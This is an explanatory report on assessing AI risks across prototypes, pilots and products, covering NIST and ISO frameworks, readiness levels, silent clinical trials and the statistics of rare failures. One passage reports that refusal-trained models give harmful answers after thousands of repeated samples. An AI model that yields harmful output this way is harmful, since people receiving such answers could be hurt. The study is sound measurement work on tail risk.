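# Risk assessment for AI systems, from prototypes and internal experiments to widely used products

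## What an AI risk assessment is and how systems differ in reach and maturity

An AI risk assessment is an organisation's attempt to find out what harm an AI system could do, judge how likely and how severe that harm would be, and decide whether it is acceptable. Companies, public bodies and research groups assess very different systems, from demonstrations that a few colleagues try for an afternoon to products that hundreds of millions of people use. Much of the method is older than AI. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1970s, when nuclear power experts debated how likely a catastrophic accident was and whether anyone could manage the risk. Risk science emerged as a separate discipline in the 1980s.

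Organisations cannot give every system the same scrutiny, because fully assessing every quick demonstration would leave little time for other work, and a brief review of a product with millions of users would miss a great deal. How much scrutiny a system needs depends on how far it has developed, how many people it affects and what it can do, and these factors do not always increase together.

AI systems range from prototypes to widely used products, and a single system can be both at different times. For example, a pharmacy chain might develop a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Five colleagues would try it first, then 300 staff would use it at work, then 2,000 patients would use it in a pilot, and finally the general public would ask it 10 million questions a day.

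### Risk and its parts

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Three other terms help break risk down. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Exposure is how many people come into contact with the hazard and how often. Severity is how bad the resulting harm is.

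Suppose the chatbot sometimes tells people with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. Patients normally take this medicine once a week, and daily doses can kill. The chatbot's tendency to give that answer is the hazard. If only five colleagues ever see the answer and none of them takes methotrexate, the exposure and the risk are both close to zero, even though patients would later face the same hazard. The developer might block all answers about doses of certain medicines and send users to a pharmacist instead. Some bad answers will still get past the block. The risk that remains after such safeguards is called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

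Standards differ over whose losses count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. If the pharmacy chain insures itself against lawsuits, its own risk falls, but the patient on daily methotrexate is no safer. The paper excludes such transfers of risk from its account of mitigation because they do not themselves reduce harm.

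An impact assessment is narrower than a risk assessment. The final draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), describes it as a formal, documented process in which an organisation considers a system's benefits and harms to individuals, groups and societies. The pharmacy chain might write one before its pilot, recording that the chatbot gives worse answers to patients with limited English, and update it when the system or its users change. Managers then use the findings in the wider risk assessment, where they also weigh cost, law and the organisation's appetite for risk.

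### Why a model evaluation is only one input

A model evaluation tests what a model does under set conditions and usually produces a score. Suppose pharmacists write 1,000 questions and a chatbot answers 970 of them correctly. If the questions are a fair sample, its true accuracy is probably between 96 and 98 per cent. That is useful to know, but the risk also depends on what the errors are, because a wrong dose of methotrexate could kill someone while a wrong brand name would be a nuisance. The developer also does not know whether patients ask the questions that pharmacists imagine, or how many patients would act on a wrong answer without checking it. It does not know what those patients would have done without the chatbot either, and NIST lists the need for some human baseline among the difficulties of measuring AI risk.

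Wilson and colleagues reviewed published studies of fairness in hiring software and found that only one of 21 common metrics could quantify probabilistic uncertainty. Three quarters of the time, researchers did not estimate how much their results might vary. The review covers only fairness in hiring, so the proportions may differ for medical tests or tests of dangerous capabilities.

Their worked example uses a traditional legal threshold, which treats a hiring process as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. For a tool with an expected ratio of 0.85, widening the spread of outcomes around that average raises the probability of an unfair result by more than 60 per cent in the example. When the expected ratio is 0.75, a wider spread lowers the probability, because more of the outcomes fall above the threshold. An assessor who has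 only the average cannot see these differences in risk.

More evidence can reduce the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not the uncertainty that comes from randomness. Wilson and colleagues suggest that assessors express ignorance as a range, such as a 25 to 50 per cent chance that a model gives inaccurate information, rather than as a single figure like 40 per cent. They also want assessors to state how strong the knowledge behind the range is, which they distinguish from the quality of the work. Almost every assessment of a prototype is based on little data and so rests on weak knowledge, but a careful one may still be a better piece of work than a careless assessment based on plenty of data.

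Evidence about likelihood therefore has to come from several sources. Those in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that sets out the framework's activities, include past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the development team. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has four methods for estimating likelihood: analysis of the model, historical data, expert judgement, and experiments and monitoring during early releases.

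### The steps that general frameworks share

Ziosi and colleagues find that risk management standards share a common core, though details vary. For the chatbot, the process is roughly as follows. The developer sets the context by deciding who the chatbot is for, where people will use it and how much error is tolerable. It identifies what could go wrong, from invented drug interactions to leaked health records. It analyses how likely and how severe each possibility is, then judges the results against the limits it set at the start. Where a risk is too high, the developer treats it by changing the system or restricting its use. Monitoring afterwards shows whether the estimates were accurate. Standards call the judging step "risk evaluation", which can be confusing because "evaluation" in AI usually means a test of a model.

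Analysing and judging risks can be quite mechanical. Teams that follow the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5 per cent, and a 5 means one above 80 per cent. The team compares the result with the organisation's risk appetite and then avoids, limits, transfers or accepts the risk. The method is quick and gives colleagues a specific score to discuss. However, it gives a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score as a very likely but trivial problem (5 × 1), and its lowest likelihood band includes both a one-in-thirty chance and a one-in-a-million chance. That may be tolerable for a pilot, but in a product that answers 10 million questions a day, a one-in-thirty chance of failure per question would mean about 330,000 failures a day, while a one-in-a-million chance would mean about 10.

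NIST arranges similar work under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, Map sets the context and identifies impacts, Measure tests and tracks the risks, and Manage deals with them. NIST does not fix their order, but expects most users to begin with Map once governance is in place. After Map, an organisation should know enough to make a first go/no-go decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Later, under Manage, it determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed, according to the NIST wording reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

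Under NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, risk management ideally begins with planning and design and continues throughout a system's life. Developers should test before deployment and regularly during operation. The effort depends on the risk, and NIST reserves its most thorough process for systems that could cause serious injury or death. The medicines chatbot would seem to qualify from its first day. But NIST also ties priority to the context of use, and use by five colleagues who know that the answers may be wrong is much safer than use in a clinic. The framework contains no formula for weighing the severity of possible harm against the context of use. Version 1.0 remains current while NIST revises it. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) page, the White House asked in July 2025 for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate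 change, which concern content more than procedure.

CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary of the published standard, lists design, deployment and any significant change as the main occasions for an assessment. The standard's final draft has a longer list of changes that should prompt an organisation to consider reassessment, including new users, new data, different performance and a different legal setting, and the reassessment should come before the change. So the pharmacy chain should reopen its assessment before it extends its system from staff to patients, even if the code hasn't changed.

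If effort should match risk, an organisation needs to know the risk before it decides how thoroughly to assess it. The same ISO/IEC draft suggests triage, in which a shorter assessment shows whether a system is high-risk and needs the full one. An organisation that works this way should write down what it means by "high-risk". A model's technical details alone will not determine whether a system is high-risk. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026) gives the example of a company that estimates people's disposable income to target advertisements, and a bank that estimates the same quantity to decide on housing loans. The bank's model is more complex, but the larger difference is that a bad estimate by the bank can lead to somebody losing a home.

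### Reach and two kinds of maturity

Reach is how many people a system affects and how often people use it. A system can affect people who don't use it, such as housing loan applicants, who may never see the bank's model. NIST warns that the people a system harms are not always the ones who operate it.

System maturity is how far a system has moved from idea to routine operation. Engineers often grade it with numbered readiness levels. Maturity is easy to confuse with reach because the two tend to grow together, but a system can have one without the other. A hospital's dose calculator may be mature after ten years of use and still have only twelve users, while a large internet company can release an immature, week-old feature to everyone who uses its search engine at once.

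Organisational maturity is how well the people assessing a system have developed their own processes for handling risk. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, built a scale for it at Microsoft from interviews and focus groups with 90 specialists and practitioners. The scale has 24 dimensions, such as leadership, tooling and the timing of responsible-AI work, each with five levels from "latent" to "leading". Collaboration between disciplines came up as the main driver of maturity. The researchers advise against averaging the dimensions into one score, since a top mark for tools does not have the same effect as a top mark for leadership and culture. They also expect maturity to differ between teams in the same organisation.

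The scale describes what practitioners regard as good practice. Vorvoreanu and colleagues had not piloted it with teams when they published it, so it is not evidence that organisations at level 4 cause less harm than those at level 2. It also rates organisations and teams, not systems. A company with an excellent review process can have a dreadful prototype and, probably more worryingly, a six-person start-up with no review process can have a product with millions of users.

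### Prototypes, pilots, experiments, internal use and products

A prototype is an early version of an intended product, which a team builds to learn whether the idea works. The chatbot is a prototype when five colleagues try it. A pilot is real use by a limited number of people for a limited time, and it differs from a prototype because people rely on the output. A prototype can become a pilot without anyone deciding that it should. If one of the five colleagues checks her father's prescription on the chatbot and changes what he takes, she is relying on it for a patient's treatment with no safeguards in place.

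An internal experiment is a training run, test or trial that an organisation carries out internally to learn something. Unlike a prototype, it need not be intended to lead to a product. An experiment can still become part of a prototype. For example, engineers might train a model on medicine leaflets to see whether its error rate falls and, if it does, put the model into a chatbot that their colleagues are trying. The prototype then lacks any checks that the engineers skipped because the model was only an experiment.

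A system is in internal use when people use it to do their jobs, but only inside the organisation that developed it. Experiments tend to gradually become internal use. For example, a researcher leaves a trial coding assistant running over the weekend, other teams find it useful, and a month later nobody wants it switched off. Because no one decided to launch it, there was no obvious moment for an assessment.

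The 300 pharmacy staff are using the chatbot internally as long as they ask it questions for their own information and check the answers. Once they start reading its answers to patients at the counter, those patients depend on the chatbot, even though only employees can log in. An assessor should then treat this use as close to a pilot with patients, or perhaps something worse, because nobody has limited the number of patients or told them about the chatbot.

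A widely used product is open to customers or the public and has very many users. Unlike a pilot, it has no limits, whatever the developer calls it. A "pilot" with open registration, no end date and 400,000 users is a product. Systems with waiting lists are harder to classify. If the pharmacy chain admits another 50,000 patients each week and has set no maximum, the system is a pilot in the first week and becomes a product some time before the twentieth. The developer needs to decide in advance when that change occurs.

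### The medicines chatbot at four sizes

The chatbot's model might be the same at all four steps. Nearly everything else that an assessor needs to know is different.

| Step | People exposed | What the developer knows | Ease of changing the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five colleagues (prototype) | Five informed adults, so long as nobody acts on an answer | A few hundred answers that someone has read; nothing about real patients | Very easy: rewrite the instructions, swap the model or drop the idea |
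| 300 staff (internal use) | Staff, and any customers they advise | Questions from trained people, who notice many errors and report some | Fairly easy, though staff have built habits around the tool |
| 2,000 patients (pilot) | Ill, elderly or pregnant people, many of them on several medicines, and their carers | How patients phrase questions and whether they follow the answers; little about rare failures | Harder: clinics have to agree and the team has to test again, but the pilot has an end date |
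| The public, 10 million questions a day | Anyone, including children and people who intend to misuse the answers | A huge record of questions, and seldom what happened to the person afterwards | Small fixes are quick; a new design upsets everything that depends on the old one, and withdrawal can itself hurt people who rely on it |

An AI system is easiest to change early on, which is a practical reason to start assessing its risks then, even though its team knows least about it at that stage. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is based on the premise that teams can deal with risks most effectively if they identify them at the outset. But an early assessment can be wrong in ways that nobody could have noticed at the time. NIST cautions that measurements taken early in a system's life may differ from later ones, that some risks may be latent at first, and that laboratory results may not match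 what happens in real settings. The five colleagues all know what methotrexate is, so their use of the system won't show what happens when someone types the name of the wrong medicine at two in the morning and believes the reply.

### Why few users does not mean low risk

For this chatbot, the table can broadly be read as a scale of rising risk. Wilson and colleagues make the same point with an untested diagnostic model, where using it on many patients puts more at stake than using it on one. The comparison works because the model can cause harm only through its use on patients, one at a time.

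The reasoning fails if the prototype changes slightly. The team might connect it to the live prescribing system so that the five colleagues can try it on realistic cases, and the connection might allow the chatbot to alter records as well as read them. The chatbot would still have five users, but its mistakes could now affect every patient in the system.

Many prototypes can do little, so their failures are small. But a newly trained model that nobody outside the developer has seen may be the most capable one the developer has, and staff may give it access to source code and computers that no customer would get. NIST allows a lower initial priority for systems that interact only with other computer systems and learn from non-sensitive data, but warns that these too can have later consequences for safety. A developer that ranked its systems by number of users would put both the prototype with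 access to prescriptions and the unreleased model last.

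## Staged review: assessing a system again as it matures

The medicines chatbot is easiest to change early on, when its developer knows least about it. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described this problem for technology in general in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, its effects are hard to predict. Once many people use it, the effects become visible, but by then so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

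Staged review partly resolves the dilemma. A developer assesses the system at set points, often called gates, and the system has to pass each one before it moves on. Each stage exposes somewhat more people to the system and produces evidence that the developer could not have had before, while the design is still fairly easy to change. The developer still has to decide with incomplete evidence, but each decision carries less risk than a single decision to release the system would. This works only if reviewers can send a system back, since a gate that every project passes just adds paperwork.

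### Ten readiness levels

NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency, grade new technology by readiness levels, with a review at each. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (2022), using a scale from 0 to 9. They thought NASA's full process was excessive for most AI systems, but also that machine learning teams usually rush.

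| Level | Main work | Who reviews or takes part | What the project has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics, a plan for obtaining data | The head of the research team | Sound hypotheses and a first "TRL card" describing the project |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Members of the research team | Scientific rigour; rough code is acceptable |
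| 2. Proof of principle | Tests under simulated conditions | The research and development team | Reproducible results; a requirements document that explains how to check each requirement |
| 3. System development | Prototype code that others can build on | Colleagues from applied AI and engineering join | Software tests; version control for models and data |
| 4. Proof of concept | Trials on real data for a possible application | Product managers and others outside research join | Practical usefulness; security, privacy and ethics checks |
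| 5. Capability | Handover from research to product development | An interdisciplinary group | Completed research checks; draft product requirements |
| 6. Application development | Product-quality code for specific uses | Software engineers, product managers and designers | Legal compliance; a second look at ethics; robustness when data change |
| 7. Integration | Connection to existing systems | Infrastructure and AI engineers, quality assurance staff | Tests of critical scenarios; a fixed dataset for comparing versions |
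| 8. Mission-ready | Trials of the final form under expected conditions | Representatives of everyone with a stake in the system | Evidence for every requirement, then a decision on whether to deploy |
| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and maintenance | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals | Records of data and performance; a decision on whether anything should go back |

The reviewers change as a system matures because the questions they need to answer change. At Level 1, a panel of scientists can judge whether an experiment is sound, and Lavin and colleagues discourage full software testing there because it would slow down work that may lead nowhere. Every review includes an ethics checklist, but the fuller discussion comes at Level 4, when the team knows what the model can do and what data it uses. Level 5 is meant to be hard to pass because passing commits the organisation to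 paying for a product.

The TRL card stays with the project throughout. It lists owners, reviewers and versions, along with what researchers tend to know but not write down, such as biases in the data and cases where the model fails. This helps because the engineers who connect a model to a hospital's records at Level 7 may never have met the people who discovered its weaknesses at Level 2.

A system has the same level as its least mature part. If the pharmacy chain uses code written last week to connect a thoroughly tested model to the live prescribing system, the system as a whole is immature.

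Each requirement also has a risk figure, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the requirement's value on a scale from 1 to 10. Suppose the chatbot must refuse to give doses of methotrexate, which the team values at 10, and it fails 1 per cent of the time. The risk is 0.1. It must also answer within three seconds, which the team values at 2, and it fails 20 per cent of the time, so the risk is 0.4. The risk figure for slow answers is therefore four times as high as the figure for potentially fatal ones. Unlike the UK toolkit's broad bands, this formula distinguishes rare failures from very rare ones. But it weights a lethal failure at most ten times as heavily as a trivial one, so a team that uses it needs a separate limit for failures that could kill.

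At the end of a level, reviewers either pass the project or list the tasks that remain. They can also send part of it back several levels, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. The reason may be technical. For example, an image model at Level 6 may turn out to need better cameras than customers have, so its team has to prove the concept again with cheaper ones. A panel may also send work back because money or priorities have changed. A switchback is compulsory when a component of a deployed system changes. The component returns to Level 7 or earlier and must pass the later reviews again, which involves much more than retraining a model on new data.

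Few projects start at Level 0. A team that uses an existing model might start at Level 3 or 4, which saves time but leaves the team poorly equipped to go back to the research stages it skipped.

### One project through the gates

One of the paper's examples began as mathematical research, which found that a model representing images in a particular curved geometry sorts them into a hierarchy without labels. Reviewers of this early work saw a possible use in computer vision. At Level 2 the team generated synthetic images with known features and found that the model could pick out unusual ones and show how they differed from the rest. That suggested two products, one to find defects in metal surfaces and another to help pathologists look for cancer in brain tissue.

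Between Levels 3 and 5, the work and its reviews led to requirements that the team could not have inferred from an accuracy score. Users needed to see how confident the model was, and a human expert had to be involved in its use. Checks on data management also showed that pathologists might use the tool mainly for slides they found difficult, which would gradually make the data it collected less like ordinary slides. The team brought in specialists to help design tests that accounted for this.

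After the factory product was deployed, differences in data between sites upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team sent the work back from Level 9 to Level 4 and added a check for such differences to the automated tests for new versions. The medical tool needed more research with clinicians, and the team later handed it to a pharmaceutical company to integrate into its own software.

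Lavin and colleagues believe that without their process, teams often discover such requirements late or not at all. That is plausible, but the examples are the developers' own accounts, and there is no comparison with similar projects that had no gates. Surprises can also continue after a system has passed every gate. A NASA project that detects meteors with cameras followed the same levels, and its researchers learned at Level 1 to distinguish meteors from the eyes of cats looking into the lens. At Level 9 they still have to watch for fireflies, which cause false alarms at stations in Australia and New Zealand.

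### Silent trials of clinical AI

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) compares the stages of testing AI in medicine with those for drugs. Researchers first test a model on past data. They then run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions about current patients but the people treating them don't see the results. Next, they use the model in live care on a small scale, which roughly corresponds to the first two phases of drug trials. They then run a large comparative trial and finally monitor the model in use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, adds a test before the silent trial, using data from other places and later periods.

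Unlike a drug, a model can be tested on patients without affecting their care, in what is called a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. The original data consisted of 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. On a fifth of these, held back for testing, the model achieved an AUROC of 0.90. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

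Between August and December 2020, researchers ran the model on 523 new scans while doctors treated the patients as usual. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

The new patients were younger than those in the original data, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. The team suspected that these differences explained the poor result, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85.

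The team had worked out the correction on those 523 scans, so good results on the same scans were weak evidence that it would last. Kwong and colleagues therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 more scans, where the AUROC was 0.91. The model that used age and side identified 97 per cent of the obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46 per cent of the others, so doctors would still have had many false alarms. The first version would have been much worse for them, and the team learned this without any infant getting the wrong treatment because of it.

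The pharmacy chain could run a silent trial in which a pharmacist answers customers' questions while the chatbot drafts its own answers, which the pharmacist can't see. This would reveal many dosing errors. It would work less well for longer conversations, because customers' follow-up questions would depend on the pharmacist's answers rather than the chatbot's. The chain also wouldn't learn whether customers believe the chatbot.

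Many published silent trials measure less than they could. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Most reported technical scores such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against patients' actual clinical condition, and there was relatively little on how staff would work with the tool. The researchers found no formal guidelines for running such trials. One of them, Melissa McCradden, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that silent trials should become mandatory. She also points out that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, which suggests that each hospital needs some local evidence. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the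 lack of such evidence as a major gap.

Silent deployment can also be ethically awkward. If a model detects signs of sepsis that doctors have missed, the researchers may have information that could help a patient. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, notes that silent deployment complicates informed consent in randomised trials.

### Small-scale live use

In the next stage, a few clinicians see the system's output and may act on it. Vasey and colleagues wrote a guideline called DECIDE-AI for reporting studies at this stage, with contributions from 151 experts in 18 countries. Its 27 items include the version tested, the training users received, how often they disagreed with the system and why, what errors occurred, and how users' performance changed with practice. DECIDE-AI warns that following it is no proof of quality, since researchers can report all of this about a badly designed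 study.

The experts disagreed about whether developers should change a system during a study. A change halfway through a large trial can make the results impossible to interpret, but a major purpose of early use is to find and correct faults. DECIDE-AI therefore allows changes but asks researchers to report when and why they made each one and how outcomes differed afterwards. It also makes a comparison group optional, because a small study can seldom establish whether a system improves care. The experts left out users' trust in the system because there was no accepted way to measure it, even though trust affects how much a system influences decisions. That influence would matter a great deal for the chatbot.

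Organisations that buy finished tools can also assess them in stages. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (2026) describes how McLeod Health, a US health system, chose software to write up consultations. McLeod reviewed the market, tried four vendors' products in simulated consultations and began a 90-day pilot in October 2024. A buyer like this can test how well a product works for its own staff, but it has to rely on the vendor for information about the product's earlier stages.

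### What only a large trial can reveal

AI-supported breast screening shows why the last stage of review before routine use can be worthwhile. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas for them. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

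The developers had already trained and tested the system on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Early analyses of the trial had found that radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and that 29 per cent more cancers were detected. But finding more cancers does not necessarily make women better off, because the extra ones might be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, while radiologists continued to miss the dangerous ones.

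The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the screening has missed them. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio between these rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and they narrowly succeeded. ecancer presents the result as a 12 per cent reduction, but the data are also compatible with no difference or a modest increase.

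The trial also found that screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

A pilot could not have answered the question about interval cancers. With 2,000 women, half of them screened using AI, the researchers could have expected fewer than two interval cancers in each group. Even the full trial covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were all moderately or highly experienced. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, recommends continuous monitoring wherever health services introduce such tools.

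*Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations that found prospective clinical trials supported fewer than 10 per cent of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

### A model that changes every week

The Swedish trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published these results in January 2026. A developer that updated its model weekly would have released about 250 versions in that time, and it would be unclear which of them the results described.

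Lavin and colleagues' rule would also send the system back to Level 7 after each update. Developers can automate much of the work at that level, such as running every new version on the same reference data and critical scenarios. But a panel representing everyone with a stake in the system can't meet each week to go through every requirement, so the developer needs a way to decide which changes deserve human attention.

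*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends matching how often each claim about a system is checked to how often its subject changes. Automated tools would monitor behaviour and configuration continuously, while claims about things that change more slowly could be checked less often. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) did not agree on how often to update risk models, but generally thought that fixed dates were not enough and that important new evidence should also prompt an update. They also wanted developers to record the assumptions behind each estimate, so that developers can tell which assumptions new information has undermined.

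Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, applies a similar idea to test results. Each result would have an expiry date and a record of the exact configuration tested and the components it depends on. Changing a component would invalidate only the results that depend on it. If the pharmacy chain replaced the chatbot's model, it would have to retest the answers, but not the access controls that prevent any model from altering patient records. This would save a lot of work, though Srivastava has not tested whether it leads to better decisions.

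It is hard to know what depends on what. Lavin and colleagues cite a principle among machine learning engineers that "changing anything changes everything", because the parts of these systems affect one another in ways that are hard to trace. The Toronto team's result depended on a file format, which probably nobody would have thought to list as a dependency. An expiry date gives some protection against such omissions because it requires a new test even when no one has noticed a relevant change.

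### A model with no fixed use

Readiness levels assume that by about Level 5 a team knows what its system is for. The developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know this, because customers may use the same model to summarise meetings, write software or advise patients.

One solution is for the developer to assess what the model can do, and for each organisation that builds on it to take its own application through the later gates. This suits Srivastava's unit of assessment, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, data and setting. The pharmacy chain would have to test its chatbot on questions about medicines even if the underlying model had performed well elsewhere. According to Lavin and colleagues, the usual practice in industry is to take a trained model, adjust it with some of the organisation's own data and go straight to deployment, which skips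 Levels 5 to 7.

This division doesn't cover what happens inside the developer before any customer has the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most advanced developers probably already need continuous assessment by outside evaluators who can follow changes in how the developer's staff use AI and check that corrections keep working. The precedents it cites include US meat plants, which can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, and the largest American banks, where a regulator keeps staff on site. The drawback is that evaluators have to commit staff permanently, and developers have to host them while protecting secrets and security. Periodic reviews may be adequate where internal systems change slowly, although according to the paper this will probably be uncommon.

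### A prototype that never reaches a gate

A review gate usually works only if someone requests the review, and a prototype can become a pilot without anyone doing so. If the five colleagues shared the chatbot's link, forty branch staff could end up using it at the counter without a review, while the organisation's records still showed a prototype with five users.

More demanding reviews would not prevent this and might encourage it by giving people more reason to avoid them. Making permission expire would help more. In Srivastava's proposal, a named person authorises a system for a limited period and under stated conditions, and controls outside the model enforce the limits on what it can do. For a prototype, the developer could restrict access to five named accounts and have the system switch off after six weeks unless somebody renews the permission. The developer would then have to go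 to a reviewer to add a sixth user or keep the system running into a seventh week. Staff could still share a password, but the prototype would not remain in use just because everyone had forgotten about it.

### Whether organisations reassess in practice

For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), Lu, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at an Australian research institute between February and April 2021. They concluded that teams usually did a "done-once-and-forget" risk assessment at one step of development. One interviewee described a lengthy privacy assessment that had led to useful controls. Another asked when an assessment of a system that keeps changing could ever be complete. A third said that whether something still worked in ten years was outside the team's control and not really its concern.

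The study covered 21 people at a single institute, most working on research projects whose systems might never have had many users. It is also too old to describe current practice. Newer evidence is mostly about what organisations should do or have promised to do. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found repeated calls in the literature for clear ownership of clinical models, channels for feedback and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them in routine use.

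*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the published safety policies of companies that develop the most advanced models. It gave Google DeepMind 10 per cent for how it would feed new risks found after deployment back into its analysis of how harm could occur. The company had committed to updating its risk areas and capability thresholds at least once a year, but had not explained how a newly discovered risk would lead to a fresh analysis before then. The score is for the published policy, and Google DeepMind may reassess its models more often than the policy requires.

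## Reach: why rare failures matter once millions use a system

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. A pilot of the medicines chatbot with 2,000 patients can pass every review without revealing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 questions. If each patient asks one question a day, that failure will occur about once every 50 days. When the public asks 10 million questions a day, it will occur about 100 times a day at the same failure rate.

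Uses are easy to count. A low failure rate is much harder to measure, because most tests will show nothing.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the pharmacy chain asks its chatbot n questions, drawn at random from those that patients ask, and every answer is right. If the chatbot's failure rate is p, the chance that one answer is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

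(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation works for n above 30, and statisticians call it the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

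| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Upper bound on expected failures a day, at 10 million questions | Chance that the tests would have shown a 1-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | 63% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | Almost 100% |

To show that it should expect at most one failure a day, the chain would need about 30 million tests without a failure. If checking each answer took a minute, it would take one pharmacist about 290 working years to check them all, and the chain would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

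The 30,000 failures a day in the second row are an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds as conservative estimates in later calculations may backfire. Suppose the chain tests one chatbot on 1,000 questions and a rival on 10,000, and neither fails. The rival's upper bound is ten times lower, but only because the chain tested it more. The paper recommends that analysts also use what they already know, which here might include the error rates of similar chatbots.

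AI developers often report zero failures too. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". One study they cite found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model in 2,800 trials. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a misgrading rate of up to about 1 in 930. The researchers also compared a small model with a version trained to write more secure code. They typically saw no failures in 2,000 attempts by each model, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

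Asking each question once can also miss failures because language models choose their words partly at random. The same question may get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Few people would ask the same thing 10,000 times, but a large population of users together might.

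### Rare conversations at the scale of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of serious distress, which are given in the table. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these shares into numbers of people when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million users by February 2026, and its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion by September. The last column assumes that the shares stayed the same, though they may have changed.

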